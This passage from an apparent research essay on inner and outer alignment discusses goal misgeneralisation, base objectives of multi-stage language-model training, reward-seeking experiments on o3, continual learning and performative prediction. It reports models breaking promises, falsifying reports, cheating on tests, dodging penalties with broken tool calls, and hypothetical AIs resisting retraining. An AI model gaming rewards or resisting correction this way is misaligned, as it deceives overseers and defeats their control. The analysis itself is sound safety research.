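Whether an agent has misgeneralised depends on the objective it was meant to learn. This is easy to overlook in CoinRun, where the coin is the obvious goal, but the intended objective is less obvious in another of the maze experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 episodes, it went to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines, but it did very well if it was meant to collect yellow things.

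Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define this kind of ambiguity formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. They prove that if pursuing Ũ would score very badly on U under some other distribution, then any training method that could return any of the policies optimal in training could return one that pursues Ũ there. The result shows only that this is possible, and a method with a suitable inductive bias could avoid it.

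The paper applies this to a model that predicts whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels all the training examples correctly, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" earn the same score. The two objectives produce different labels for code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues want a model that reports what it believes, and they count imitating the engineer as the failure.

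But in their set-up the training objective U is agreement with the engineer's best guess. A model that imitates the engineer maximises U everywhere, including on the subtle errors, so by their definition its goal has not misgeneralised. A model that correctly reports an error the engineer would miss scores 0 for that report. As with merges and usefulness, the diagnosis depends on the base objective. The imitator is inner aligned if that objective is U, but it is an inner alignment failure if the objective is reporting the truth about the code.

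### Tests without a right answer

An experimenter can also measure what an agent prefers without calling any preference correct. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 108 agents in small mazes. Each agent first learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, from a set of three colours and four shapes. Most of the agents then trained on another goal. The tests used every pair from a larger set of 24 objects, which included a new colour and two new shapes. The researchers ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first.

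For an agent trained on a single object, 253 of these pairs don't contain that object. The reward function gives +1 only for that object, so choosing either object in those 253 pairs earns no reward. To call one choice right, somebody would have to decide whether a black cross or a red ring is the better substitute for a red cross.

The agents' choices were nevertheless quite consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young scored each object and assumed that the agent would usually choose the object with the higher score. On pairs they had not used to set the scores, this predicted the more frequent choice 89.73 per cent of the time. The training reward didn't require this consistency. As with CoinRun, the result describes behaviour and doesn't show that the network contains a list of scores.

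Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line had been influenced more by colour, although it also used a convolutional network, a common design for processing images. The general type of network is therefore not enough to predict whether an agent trained on red doors will go for doors or for red objects.

Brown and Young had more success with a model that takes the training history into account. It assigns a value to each colour and shape and simulates how training would change these values. After they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. The evidence comes from one kind of maze, one training algorithm and one run for each training history.

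Failure rates from the other experiments are harder to generalise. Shah and colleagues warn that we can learn little about how common goal misgeneralisation is from examples designed to produce it. In the dish game, for example, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's to make a clear failure more likely.

The agents trained in two stages also kept some of their earlier preferences. An agent could still value the colour or shape of its first goal after the second stage, even if the second goal had neither. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The second reward function alone therefore doesn't explain these agents' preferences. Anyone comparing those preferences with the base objective would have to decide whether that objective still includes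 the first reward function.

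## What is the base objective of a language model trained in several stages?

The agents that Brown and Young trained in two stages kept some of the preferences they had learned under their first reward. A language model in 2026 goes through several kinds of training, each with its own score, so a claim that it is misaligned with "the base objective" is incomplete unless it specifies the training stage.

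### The score at each stage

Vedder gives a short history of these stages in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 and beyond, developers kept next-word prediction as the objective and added more text from the web. From about 2023, they also designed curricula that moved from broad text to high-quality conversations and code. They later added reinforcement learning environments.

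Let $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to text y after text x. Common versions of the scores are:

| Stage | What the model does | Score to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Predicts the next part of existing documents | $\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ |
| Imitation | Predicts answers that developers chose as good | $\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(a^*_i \mid q_i)$ |
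| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Writes its own answers, which a second network rates | $\mathbb{E}[R(q,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}})$ |
| Reinforcement learning from automatic checks | Writes its own answers, which a program tests | $\mathbb{E}[c(q,a)]$ |

Here q is a request, a is an answer the model wrote, a* is an answer the developers chose, and c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The KL term measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was at the start of this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

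Pretraining and imitation score the probabilities a model gives to existing text, while the two kinds of reinforcement learning score text the model produced. An internal objective that ranks finished answers is therefore directly comparable with R or c, but not with the pretraining and imitation scores.

The stages can also rank models differently. Suppose that on the web, the right answer follows a certain question 60 per cent of the time and a popular wrong answer follows it the other 40 per cent. Model A reproduces these proportions, and model B gives the right answer 99 per cent of the time. The developers' chosen answers are always right. Their reward model scores the right answer 0.9 and the wrong one, which sounds convincing, 0.7.

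| Score on this question | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pretraining loss, in bits | 0.97 | 2.67 | A |
| Imitation loss, in bits | 0.74 | 0.01 | B |
| Average reward from the reward model | 0.82 | 0.90 | B |
| Share of answers that pass an automatic check | 0.60 | 0.99 | B |

Model A has the lowest possible expected loss in pretraining. If it still gave wrong answers after the later stages, its developers would call that a failure because they would be judging it by a score from a later stage.

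### One objective or several?

It is tempting to add the scores together and call the total the base objective, but no stage of training used that total. Each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} \;\to\; \theta_{\text{imitation}} \;\to\; \theta_{\text{RL}}.$$

If many models do equally well in the last stage, the earlier stages help determine which one the developers get. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes pretraining as teaching a model to write like many different people. Instruction-tuning then narrows this range to an assistant character, constraining some traits, such as helpfulness, more strongly than others, such as honesty. The character can still drift substantially during reinforcement learning.

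The KL term brings the earlier stages into the objective itself. Its best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(a \mid q) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{R(q,a)/\beta}.$$

Suppose model A is the reference model and β is 0.1. The best policy under the full formula then gives the right answer 92 per cent of the time and scores 0.858. A model that always gave the right answer would get a higher reward from the reward model, but the penalty would bring its score down to 0.849. Anyone who takes the full formula as the base objective must therefore accept that the best model still makes some of the reference model's mistakes. However, most people who ask whether a model shares the training objective mean R alone.

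A company that trains a model with automatic checks may use thousands of tasks, each with its own program for testing answers. On the rule reading, the base objective is a collection of rules, and none of them covers a user's question about whether to leave a job. On the population and dataset readings, whoever defines the objective must also specify how much each task counts.

Which training stage matters depends on the claim. GPT-3 went through only pretraining, so Kokotajlo's question concerned the first row of the table. A claim that a coding model has learned to pass tests instead of solving problems concerns the last row. If a chatbot refuses to continue a hateful rumour that most websites would continue, its pretraining loss on that text is high, but nobody would call the refusal an inner alignment failure.

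### Is a written specification a base objective?

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. A document like this expresses the designers' intention, but gradient descent can't use it until someone turns it into training text or scores.

Companies can have human raters follow the document, have another model grade answers by it, or use it to generate examples. The RLHF Book's lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 as a "training input". Anthropic sampled principles from it when producing training data. According to the lecture, the constitution doesn't describe how the final model behaves, and may not even describe how Anthropic intends it to behave.

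Suppose a specification forbids flattery, but a grading model that reads it still approves 30 of 100 flattering answers. The specification's text is part of the scoring rule, but the scores depend on how the grader interprets it. A model that learns to flatter in such cases has an outer alignment problem if the base objective is the grader's score, because the 30 approvals are then errors in the base objective. The same model has an inner alignment problem if the base objective is the specification itself. The 2019 definition fits the grader's score better, because training used that score to select the model.

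### What is a correct prediction for a new prompt?

A user's unfinished prompt has no actual next word to check a prediction against. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the world seen through "cameras", the processes that record events as text and collect that text for training. A prompt is then evidence about what the cameras have recorded, and the prediction is what they would probably record next.

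This gives a meaning to prompts that occur in no source text. Let w stand for a possible origin of the text, such as a pharmacy manual or a web forum. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_w P(w \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, w).$$

The sum can have a value even if nobody has written x, because a predictor can estimate how likely x is to come from each kind of writer. Suppose the nurse's half-typed question about a drug dose could come from a manual that is right 99 per cent of the time, a forum that is right 60 per cent of the time, or a list of exam options of which a quarter are right. If the probabilities of these sources are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the correct dose should get a probability of 0.76. If they are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, it should get 0.64. Similar texts in the training data would narrow the range of reasonable source probabilities, but may not determine a single set.

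This approach extends the population reading by adding assumptions about where text comes from. Two predictors can fit every training document equally well but treat a new prompt as coming from different sources. For example, one might treat a page dated 2040 as written in 2040, and the other might treat it as fiction written earlier. Which treatment is correct depends on whether the population includes future text.

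Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues are particularly concerned about a third origin. If someone prompts a model for a brilliant research paper from the future, the most likely author may be an advanced AI system, perhaps one with harmful aims. An accurate predictor would write what that system would write. The output could therefore be dangerous even if the predictor's objective matched the training objective perfectly.

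### Training stories

Hubinger replied to Kokotajlo by setting aside the question about GPT-3's base objective and asking for its *training story* instead. According to the definition quoted in Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, a training story consists of a *training goal*, which describes the mechanism of the model the developers hope to get, and a *training rationale*, which explains why training would produce that model instead of another.

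For the maze, the goal could be a network that recognises doors by their shape and plans a route to the nearest one. This description implies what the agent should do at a blue door, so nobody has to decide whether the reward function applied there. The red-door mazes are a problem for the rationale, because they give no reason to expect training to produce a network that uses shape.

Kokotajlo thought it would be unfortunate to abandon terms that many people used, but Hubinger denied proposing to abandon them. The terms "base objective", "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" still suit one type of training story, in which developers want a model that optimises a specified objective. In Hubinger's later definitions, which Turner also quotes, outer alignment means finding a loss that it would be desirable for a model to optimise, and inner alignment means finding a rationale that leads to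 a model that optimises that loss.

Hubinger held that people usually don't want a language model to optimise its training loss. Those who are optimistic about language models hope they will generalise in some better way than by optimising predictive accuracy. It may be true that a model won't simply learn to optimise its training loss, but knowing this doesn't help if nobody wanted it to. The difficulty did not come from the type of training, since GPT-3's was quite ordinary.

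The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar view in an interview that Turner quotes. Christiano doubts that one can label some parts of a system outer alignment and others inner alignment. The terms fit a particular plan, which is to develop an objective that captures what people want and then build a system that adopts it.

Kokotajlo worried that training stories would make it easier for developers to believe "happy fairy tales". Under the older terms, anyone who builds a powerful system has to admit that its programmed objective differs from human values, because a philosopher can easily point out differences. With a training story, the developer can say that the model does what they meant. Another participant replied that alignment researchers already face this danger everywhere, and that calling the explanation a story makes the danger more obvious. Kokotajlo still expected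 the problem to get worse, but put little trust in that intuition and was content to see how the approach worked.

The worry is partly justified when the goal is vague. "A model that tries to help the user" describes an intention, which engineers could not compare with a network's workings. A useful training story has to be specific enough for evidence to count against it. For a 2026 model, the rationale might be that pretraining teaches it what honest experts write, imitation makes it answer like one, and reinforcement learning improves its skills without changing its honesty. Experiments can test whether reinforcement learning has this effect.

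### Misalignment under every reasonable reading

Kokotajlo also proposed a way to keep the original terms. Researchers would admit that the base objective is somewhat ambiguous, list several reasonable interpretations of it, and take the classic arguments to be about models misaligned with every one of these interpretations.

Suppose a model answers the nurse's question with a dangerous dose because it wants to cause harm, although both the text that really followed and typical internet text would give the right dose. That model is misaligned under either definition of correct prediction. A model that writes "Trump" after an undated opening from 2021 gets the actual next word wrong but may predict typical 2019 text perfectly. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, we would make no claim about this second model, which seems right, since the dispute is only about what "correct prediction" means.

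The proposal works less well if the list includes the dataset reading. No model can be pseudo-aligned on that reading, so no model, including the red-seeking agent, would be pseudo-aligned on every reading. Kokotajlo had described the candidates closest to what OpenAI did as the best in some sense, so excluding them needs a reason. One reason is that calling a model pseudo-aligned is a claim about its behaviour outside training, and such a claim, true or false, cannot be stated on the dataset reading.

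The list of readings also affects how strong a claim about alignment is. Each extra reading gives a model another chance to count as aligned, so a model's defender will want a longer list than its critic. They could publish their lists and see whether they still disagree.

Kokotajlo saw the ambiguity as an argument against assuming that a model trained on an objective will pursue that objective. One can ask people who assume this what exactly the model will pursue: predictive accuracy on any text, accuracy on the assumption that the text comes from the training dataset, or reward, in which case it would seize its reward channel if it could. All three fit the training about equally well, so whichever they choose, they should admit that the model might have learned another. This is a good reply to the assumption, but it does not show that the differences are dangerous, since many could be as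 harmless as getting a president's name wrong.

### Does reinforcement learning teach models to please the grader?

The researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI behind *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used their invented documents to test one of these possibilities. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style, and a second copy on the reverse. If G is the grader, D is the other authority and f is the style, the measure is

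$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model's style follows the grader.

The second authority is necessary because models infer one party's preferences from another's. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. A model that copies a grader's taste might likewise have the objective of serving users and infer that they share that taste.

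Each account of an authority's preference consisted of about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never how AI models behaved, so the model could not simply imitate an example. The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little.

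A more serious test set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to complete its work. These are the rates at which copies of an early and a late version broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
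| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early version did before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the copies is therefore better evidence than either copy's rate alone.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in a second honesty test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. They also checked the method on models with known tendencies. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whether they had trained a model to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had trained another model to cheat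 on tests, and that model's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released model behaved. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and did not find it. Training against automatic checks evidently does not always make a model favour the grader, and developers whose training story assumes that reinforcement learning only improves skills would have to test that assumption on their own model.

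### Is a reward-seeking model inner aligned?

Suppose a company trains a coding model on 1,000 tasks, and the automatic tests are wrong in 20 of them. A model that always writes the program the user asked for gets an average reward of 0.98. A reward-seeking model works out how to pass the faulty tests too and gets 1. If the base objective is the reward from the tests, the reward-seeking model matches it better, both on the dataset and on a population of tasks with the same share of faulty tests. If the base objective is a rule that gives 1 for solving the user's problem, the reward-seeking model has an inner alignment failure.

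A model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake can therefore be inner aligned under a strict reading of the 2019 definition, even while acting against its developers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls it a clear alignment failure when a model takes the action it thinks the grader rewards over the one its developers intend. That judgement compares the model with the developers' intention, so it doesn't settle whether this is a failure of inner or outer alignment.

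Following an invented grader preference also doesn't show that a model has an objective other than the reward. No grader at OpenAI rewarded double quotation marks, so the models in the experiment gained nothing by using them. But they had false beliefs about the reward, so their objective could still have been to get it.

Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that seeks approval for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Both kinds of model follow the grader while it is watching, so both can show a large gap. The second kind has a different final objective and would stop trying to please graders once they couldn't affect anything it cared about. It is pseudo-aligned on the rule reading even if its rewards in training were perfect. Researchers can't tell from the grader gap alone which kind of model they have.

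Even the first kind is hard to classify outside grading, where, as the same study points out, there may be no approval for the model to pursue. In the comments on *Physics of RL*, a post about when reward-seeking emerges, its author suggests that such a model might behave perfectly well if it worked out what a good reward model would reward in that situation. This model would be pursuing the reward function, whereas one that tried to restart the grading process would be pursuing the reward signal.

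Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* warns against focusing on reward alone. A classic reward-seeker wants a high reward in the current episode, but the post considers several similar motivations about as plausible, or more so, and says they carry different risks. For instance, a model might want to be the version its developers keep. It would earn high rewards to that end, but it would also have a reason to influence how the developers choose between versions.

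Turner concludes that inner alignment with a grader is the wrong aim. Suppose developers want an AI to make diamonds and train it to care about how many diamonds a grader expects from its plans. If the training succeeds completely, the AI will look for plans that the grader overrates. Turner is 95 per cent confident that graders of real-world plans will overrate some of them. He would rather have an AI that cares about diamonds, even though that AI would count as an inner alignment failure relative to the grader.

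### Why more varied training may not help

In the maze and in CoinRun, a few extra levels could separate the intended goal from the unintended one. Extra tasks don't separate a reward-seeker from an honest model in the same way, because a reward-seeker can work out what the grader will reward in each new task. If the grader is always right, both models get perfect scores however many tasks there are.

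More tasks may even favour the reward-seeker. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on habits suited to the task. Let p be the share that involve reasoning about reward, and let g be their advantage in average score. In its simplest form, the share changes according to an equation also used for natural selection:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \alpha\, p(1-p)\, g.$$

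The constant α sets the speed of learning. Habits improve with practice too, so the advantage may disappear before reward-seeking becomes common.

Suppose that 0.1 per cent of attempts initially involve reasoning about reward, and that in a single environment the odds of such reasoning grow by a factor of e² before habits catch up. Its share then reaches only 0.7 per cent. Suppose instead that there are 41 environments, and that a tenth of each increase in such reasoning carries over to every other environment, while habits don't carry over. The growth rate is then five times as high (1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5), so the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰ in the same time and the share reaches 96 per cent.

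The result depends on the assumptions about what carries over. One commenter noted that general skills such as arithmetic also transfer between tasks without being reward-seeking, and wanted the equations to include how hard a skill is to learn. The post describes its model as a toy and proposes measuring the quantities in small experiments before trusting it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a more general theory. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the root cause.

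Such pressures are not part of the base objective on any of the three readings. The path that training takes can favour one of two models even when they tie on all three. Adding tasks changes the objective on the dataset reading, as adding levels did in CoinRun, but the new objective is no better at selecting the honest model if the grader's scores still don't distinguish the two.

### The same reward with a different instruction

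Developers can also change what a model learns without changing which behaviour they reward. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour. For example, in 2025 Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the model still used capitals but answered in English.

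Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the idea to cheating that same year. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes such prompts as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

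Let x be a coding task, u an instruction that permits cheating, and a an answer that cheats. The automatic tests ignore the instruction, so

$$r(x, a) = r(x + u, a) = 1.$$

On the rule reading, the base objective is therefore the same with and without the instruction, yet training produces models that behave differently elsewhere. If the rule is "pass the tests", a model that stops cheating when the instruction is absent may score worse by the base objective than one that cheats everywhere, though its developers will still prefer it.

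On the dataset reading, the instruction changes the base objective because it changes the inputs. A model trained without the instruction was rewarded for cheating on ordinary coding prompts, and it continues to cheat on them in deployment. For a model trained only with the instruction, ordinary prompts are outside the training distribution, so its honest answers to them neither match nor conflict with the base objective. The population reading gives the same result if every prompt in the population includes the instruction.

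The instruction also changes the diagnosis if one compares the reward with what the developers asked for. Rewarding a model for cheating on an ordinary task is bad feedback, so later cheating is an outer alignment failure. If the prompt allowed cheating, the reward is consistent with the request, and a model that later cheats without permission has generalised badly from it.

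## Where does the training distribution end if the model keeps learning or changes its own data?

The dataset reading needs a finished list of training inputs, and calling an input off-distribution requires a fixed training distribution. Both exist when a company trains a model, freezes its parameters and then releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this as the usual process for large language models. It reports that, as of January 2026, learning during use had not yet reached frontier models at scale.

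Some products already work differently. Cursor makes an editor for programmers, and its Tab model suggests the user's next edit. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company releases a version, records which suggestions users accept, and trains the next version on those records. The cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, and the model handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

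$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing nothing when p is below 25 per cent.

Each request is a deployment input when the user sees the suggestion and becomes a training input about two hours later. On the dataset reading, a bad suggestion doesn't count against the model when the user first sees it, but repeating it does once Cursor has trained on the user's rejection.

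Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that learning should never stop if a deployed agent still receives a reward and its environment is too complex for it to master. The environment may change, either for outside reasons or because of what the agent does, and the agent may meet situations that training never covered. People may also change the goal. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) therefore gives the loss for human preferences a time index and adds a penalty for moving away from earlier aligned versions. Even on the rule reading, anyone who claims that such a model has the wrong objective needs to specify the time at which they are judging it.

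### Choosing a moment

For a model that never stops learning, Shah suggested picking a moment and counting all earlier inputs that led to an update as training data and all later inputs as test data.

The diagnosis can depend on when we say the training distribution ends. Suppose the red-seeking agent keeps learning after its 1,000 red-door mazes, and every later maze has a blue door and a red ball. Its behaviour changes only after about 50 of these, so it still goes to the ball in maze 1,010.

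- If training ends at maze 1,000, the training data contain no blue doors. The red-seeking and door-seeking agents both have a dataset score of 1, so the failure is outer on the dataset reading.
- If training ends at maze 1,009, the data contain nine blue doors. The red-seeking agent scores 1,000/1,009, or 0.991, and the door-seeking agent scores 1, so the failure is inner.

Shah's own test, which asks whether the training feedback was good, gives "inner" both times, but the result can change when the feedback gets worse. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whatever satisfies its users. Some users push back when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. Over thousands of conversations, it comes to refuse less often. If training ends at release, the feedback was good and the assistant generalised badly, but if training ends six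 months later, the data include rewards for answers it should have refused to give.

For a sudden catastrophe, Shah puts the cut-off at the start of the system's plan. That doesn't help here, because the assistant has no plan and its decline doesn't begin in any single conversation.

### Does saving a note count as training?

A model can also change without any change to its parameters. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, which can affect its parameters, context, stored memories, tools or the software around it. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* similarly separates learning within a session, through an external store, and in the parameters. The Oxford article leaves memory out, because a model that looks something up still has the same parameters.

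Under the 2019 definition, the base objective is a criterion for selecting between systems, so it covers an agent's notes only if something selects them. If a user tells the maze agent that blue doors count and the agent saves this to a file, nothing has selected that note over another by score. But if a program tries several notes and keeps those that lead to higher rewards, it is selecting between systems, and the program's criterion is a base objective for the agent and its notes together.

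*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from the same series as the definition above, treats learning on the job as a new phase of training whose objective is to do well at whatever job the model has. Developers can curate the data in earlier phases but have much less control over this one. The post compares such a model to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. The model can drift less far if its updates are bounded, meaning they keep it close to the version its developers tested.

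Reviewing the data may not be enough to prevent this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models became less safe by training on their own output, even when that output contained nothing explicitly harmful.

The same series describes how an agent's objective can change through its own reasoning, with no score involved. An agent with the goals of being helpful, harmless and honest may notice that these goals conflict, decide that one comes first, and save this conclusion. One can still compare the new objective with the base objective of earlier training, but that training did not select the change.

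### How quickly feedback changes a goal

Ngo expects highly capable AI systems to keep receiving updates during deployment. For this case, *Outer vs inner misalignment* supplements its tests for fixed training with the question of how easily new rewards change a model's goals.

If a model's goals change easily, developers who notice misbehaviour can quickly train it away. When such a model causes harm, the main cause is the rewards it received during deployment, and Ngo calls this an *online outer alignment failure*. Capable systems might learn from very few examples, which would make such easily changed goals plausible.

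The model's goals may instead survive many penalties. A model punished for an action might learn only to avoid getting caught. Humans also learn quickly, yet they often keep drives from childhood despite much discouragement. When goals are this robust, Ngo returns to the test by cause, applying it to rewards from earlier in training, when the goals may have been less fixed.

Ngo asks whether a failure still counts as an online outer failure if the goals take 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates to change. At one update every two hours, roughly Cursor's pace, these would take 20 hours, 83 days and 23 years. Ngo thinks the concept is useful as a spectrum, without a boundary, but suggests that anyone who wants a boundary could compare the time needed to change the goals with the time the model needs to cause a catastrophe.

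A commenter objected that feedback will hardly matter in the most worrying cases. An AI that doesn't want its developers to change it could alter its own training so that the updates have no effect.

### Low stakes and high stakes

The comparison with catastrophe comes from Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment*, which calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes situation, a few decisions can do irreversible harm, for example by disabling human control over training.

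Christiano's formal version considers T decisions in a row. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at step t and behaves in an aligned way ever after. Let ρ be the most that one output can change this utility, and let k be the delay, in steps, before the system can learn from a decision. The aim is for the total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than the order of

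$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose this expression is the exact limit, the loss from one decision is at most 1, and k is 1. Over 10,000 decisions, the total loss is at most 100, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions, it is at most 1,000, or 0.001 per decision. If retraining takes 500 steps, the limit for a million decisions rises to 500,000, or 0.5 per decision. The limit guarantees nothing if a single decision can destroy everything of value.

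Inputs outside training are much less of a problem when the stakes are low. An agent that walks past blue doors does badly for a while, but the engineers score its routes, retrain it and lose little. They only need to score the decisions that actually arise correctly, taking into account how those decisions affect the future. Christiano therefore uses the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which is roughly outer alignment.

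The guarantee follows from known results if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, so that every downhill path leads to the bottom). A neural network's loss isn't convex, and Christiano argues only that a similar result is reasonable to expect. A system with wrong scores can also be unsafe even when stakes are low, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand. Shah considers the distinction unsuitable for classifying actual failures, because stakes are a property of the environment and the real world is always high-stakes.

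### When a model affects which data it gets

Cursor also retrains Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, on its users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours. Composer has to issue tool calls in a fixed format to read files or run commands. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer learned to issue an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided any negative reward.

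Suppose Composer can do 80 of 100 tasks, and a success earns 1 and a failure −1. If it tries them all, it averages 0.6. If it instead issues broken calls on the 20 it can't do, and a filter drops those examples, the remaining data contain only the 80 successes and the average is 1. On the dataset reading, its score is perfect. On the population reading, its score depends on whether the population includes every request or only those that passed the filter. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

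Cursor also found that Composer was asking more and more clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The data were complete in this case, but the reward was flawed. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

A model still has some influence over its data even when its reward is correct. When Tab shows no suggestion, users have nothing to accept or reject, so the next version can't learn how they would have responded to one.

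### Two objectives from one loss function

Predictions can also change the events they are about. A bank that rates a borrower as risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

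$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

In an ordinary expected loss, θ affects only the predictions. Here it also affects what happens.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin, and the same mathematics works for borrowers. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups. Its model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for group A and 0.5 − θ for group B. The predictions push the groups apart, so that the actual rates are

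$$0.5 + (0.2 + 0.25\,\theta) \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 - (0.2 + 0.25\,\theta).$$

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The performative risk then works out as

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = 0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2.$$

A model is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that the stable model brings about. In this example, a stable model's predictions have to equal the actual rates, so θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.267. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. The formula above is lowest at θ = 0.4.

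| Model | Prediction for group A | Actual default rate in group A | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before predictions had any influence (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Performatively stable (θ = 0.267) | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Performatively optimal (θ = 0.4) | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The model with the lowest loss overstates group A's default rate by 10 percentage points. Its extreme predictions cause more defaults in group A and fewer in group B, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

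If the bank repeatedly retrains the optimal model on the resulting data, θ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, then to 0.275 and 0.269, and approaches the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is suitably curved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

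Another survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), divides a change in performative risk into *learning*, which means fitting the current data better, and *steering*, which means moving the data. Going from the stable model to the optimal one raises the loss on the current data from 0.179 to 0.197. The borrowers then change their behaviour, which lowers the loss by 0.027, to 0.170.

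Both criteria use the same squared error, so the rule reading doesn't distinguish them. The population reading requires the bank to specify whether the population stays fixed while it compares models or changes with each model. A learned optimiser that chose its predictions to push group A into default could match the objective perfectly if the population changes with each model, but it would be misaligned if the population stays fixed.

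### Hidden incentives to change the data

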